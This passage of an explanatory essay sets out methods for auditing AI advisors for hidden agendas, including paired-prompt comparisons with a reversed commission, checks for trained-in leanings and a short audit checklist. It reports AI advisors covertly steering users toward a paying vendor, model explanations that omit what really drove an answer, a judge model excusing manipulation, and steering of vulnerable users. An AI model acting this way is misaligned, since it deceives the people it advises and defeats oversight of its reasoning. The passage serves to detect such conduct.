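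Smith and colleagues met this problem when they designed DISARM. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies with only moderate agreement (kappa 0.35 to 0.49). A language model's labels barely matched either person's (kappa 0.01 to 0.11). They gave up on detection and had the advisor plan each reply before writing it, including any tactic or hidden aim. DISARM took its warnings from that plan. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings can help, but an outside auditor usually can't see an advisor's plans.

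### Changing one fact and asking again

Srivastav and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that nobody knows how an advisor would have replied without the hidden agenda. A paired-prompt comparison can supply that reply for at least some agendas. The auditor asks an AI advisor the same question twice, with one fact changed, and repeats this many times because the replies vary.

In this invented example, an auditor asks an AI advisor which of two scanners, A or B, gives more scans per euro. The prices, the scan counts and the board's promise to save energy are the same in every conversation. In 100 conversations, the advisor's instructions say that B's maker pays it a commission, and in another 100 they say that A's maker does. Someone who doesn't know which version they are reading counts the replies that switch the question to energy and recommend B. They find 34 when B's maker pays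 and 6 when A's maker pays.

The difference is 28 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 100), or about 5.3 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 18 to 38 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The auditor has applied the counterfactual criterion by reversing the advisor's interest while keeping the hospital's the same.

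The comparison doesn't show which of the 34 replies were due to the commission, since roughly 6 might have appeared anyway. It also doesn't show whether the substitution was covert, so the auditor still has to read the 34 replies and count how many mention the commission. If all of them do, the advisor is promoting B openly.

This method works even with a fairly poor judge. If the judge from the first example did the counting, it would report about 30.5 reframings out of 100 instead of 34, and 9.5 instead of 6. The measured difference would shrink from 28 points to 21 but still be clear. False alarms make single flags unreliable, but here they affect both versions and largely cancel out. This only works if the judge makes the same errors in both versions, so the judge shouldn't be told who is paying.

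Two more versions would help. In the first, nobody pays the advisor. If 20 of 100 replies then raised energy and recommended B, the auditor would know that A's commission suppresses the reframing about as much as B's encourages it. In the second, nobody pays the advisor and the board has made no promise, so the advisor has less reason to raise energy and should do so less often. If it raises energy just as often, it isn't responding to what this hospital needs.

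Researchers who study bias already use similar comparisons. Ghanbari Haez describes stories about a colleague who has missed deadlines. The situation stays the same in each version, but the colleague becomes "she" and then "a 62-year-old woman". Such small changes affected how models judged the person.

Detecting a small effect takes many more replies. If the true rates were 11 and 6 percent, a typical comparison with 100 replies per version would give an interval for the difference of about −3 to 13 points, which includes zero. With 1,500 replies per version, the interval would be about 3 to 7 points.

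The method is hard to use on human advisors. An auditor would have to send different people with matching stories, and the advisor might notice that the cases were nearly identical.

### A stated reason may not be the real one

Asking the advisor why it changed the question would be much easier but unreliable, because a language model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

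Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor can't assume that an advisor's reasoning will mention a commission that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for current ones.

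A paired comparison can show that a stated reason is false or incomplete. Suppose all 34 replies that recommended B say, "I'm raising energy because of your board's promise." Both versions included the promise, so if it were the whole reason, the reframing should have appeared about as often when A's maker was paying.

Having a second model check the advisor's reasons may not help much. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained away manipulative replies as harmless.

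### Leanings that nobody can switch off

An auditor can remove a commission from a prompt, but a priority that the model acquired in training will remain in both halves of the comparison. A model that learned to favour energy saving might recommend B in 34 of 100 replies whoever pays, so the difference would be zero. That result rules out the commission as the reason for the recommendations, but not the model's own preference for energy saving.

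An auditor can look for such a leaning by giving the advisor two facts that matter equally by the principal's own criterion. For example, the auditor could say that the prices leave out electricity and repairs, and that B will save €10,000 on electricity while A will save €10,000 on repairs. A manager who cares only about cost has equal reason to hear about both. If the advisor mentions electricity in 60 of 100 replies and repairs in 10, the manager's priorities don't explain the difference. The auditor should also swap the two savings between the scanners, in case the advisor prefers B or whichever scanner comes second.

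This works less well when the considerations can't be put in euros, because there may be no neutral way to make them equal. The auditor could then ask several experienced purchasing managers what they would want an advisor to raise, and compare their lists with the advisor's replies. Comparing models from different developers can also reveal a leaning, but it won't show which model has it, and it will miss any leaning they all share.

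All these methods depend on the auditor guessing what to vary. Srivastav and colleagues cite research in which a model gave most users appropriate answers but subtly steered those who seemed vulnerable. An auditor who always writes as a confident hospital manager would miss this steering.

### An audit with limited time

The steps below begin with the checks that take the least effort and those most likely to give a clear result. An auditor who runs out of time can stop after any step.

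1. Find out what the advisor stands to gain. Read the company's instructions to an AI advisor, or ask a human one who pays them. Note any instruction to promote something or conceal it from the user.
2. Write about twenty questions that each state a criterion and have an answer you can work out yourself. Include a few with a false assumption, such as too few patients for the scanner, because a good advisor should correct those.
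3. Ask the questions with the advisor set up as its users would find it. Check each reply for a correct answer on the stated criterion. If the advisor changed the question, check whether it said so and gave a reason.
4. Decline each reframing in one short, ordinary sentence, then ask for more help with the original question. Note whether the advisor returns to the subject or becomes less helpful. Repeat a few of these conversations as someone junior or unsure.
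5. Choose the reframing that worries you most and run a paired comparison, with at least 100 replies per version. Reverse the advisor's interest first. Then change a fact about the principal that ought to affect the advice.
6. If the advisor has no obvious interest to reverse, give it two facts that matter equally by the principal's criterion and count how often it mentions each.
7. If you have access to real conversations, ask a judge one narrow question about each, such as whether the reply answers the question. Read every flagged conversation yourself, along with a random sample of the others, and don't report the number of flags as the number of substitutions.
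8. Spend any remaining time on the principals. Show a few of them the original question, the answer to it, and what you have learned about the advisor's interests. Then ask whether they are glad that the advisor changed the question, and ask again a few weeks later.
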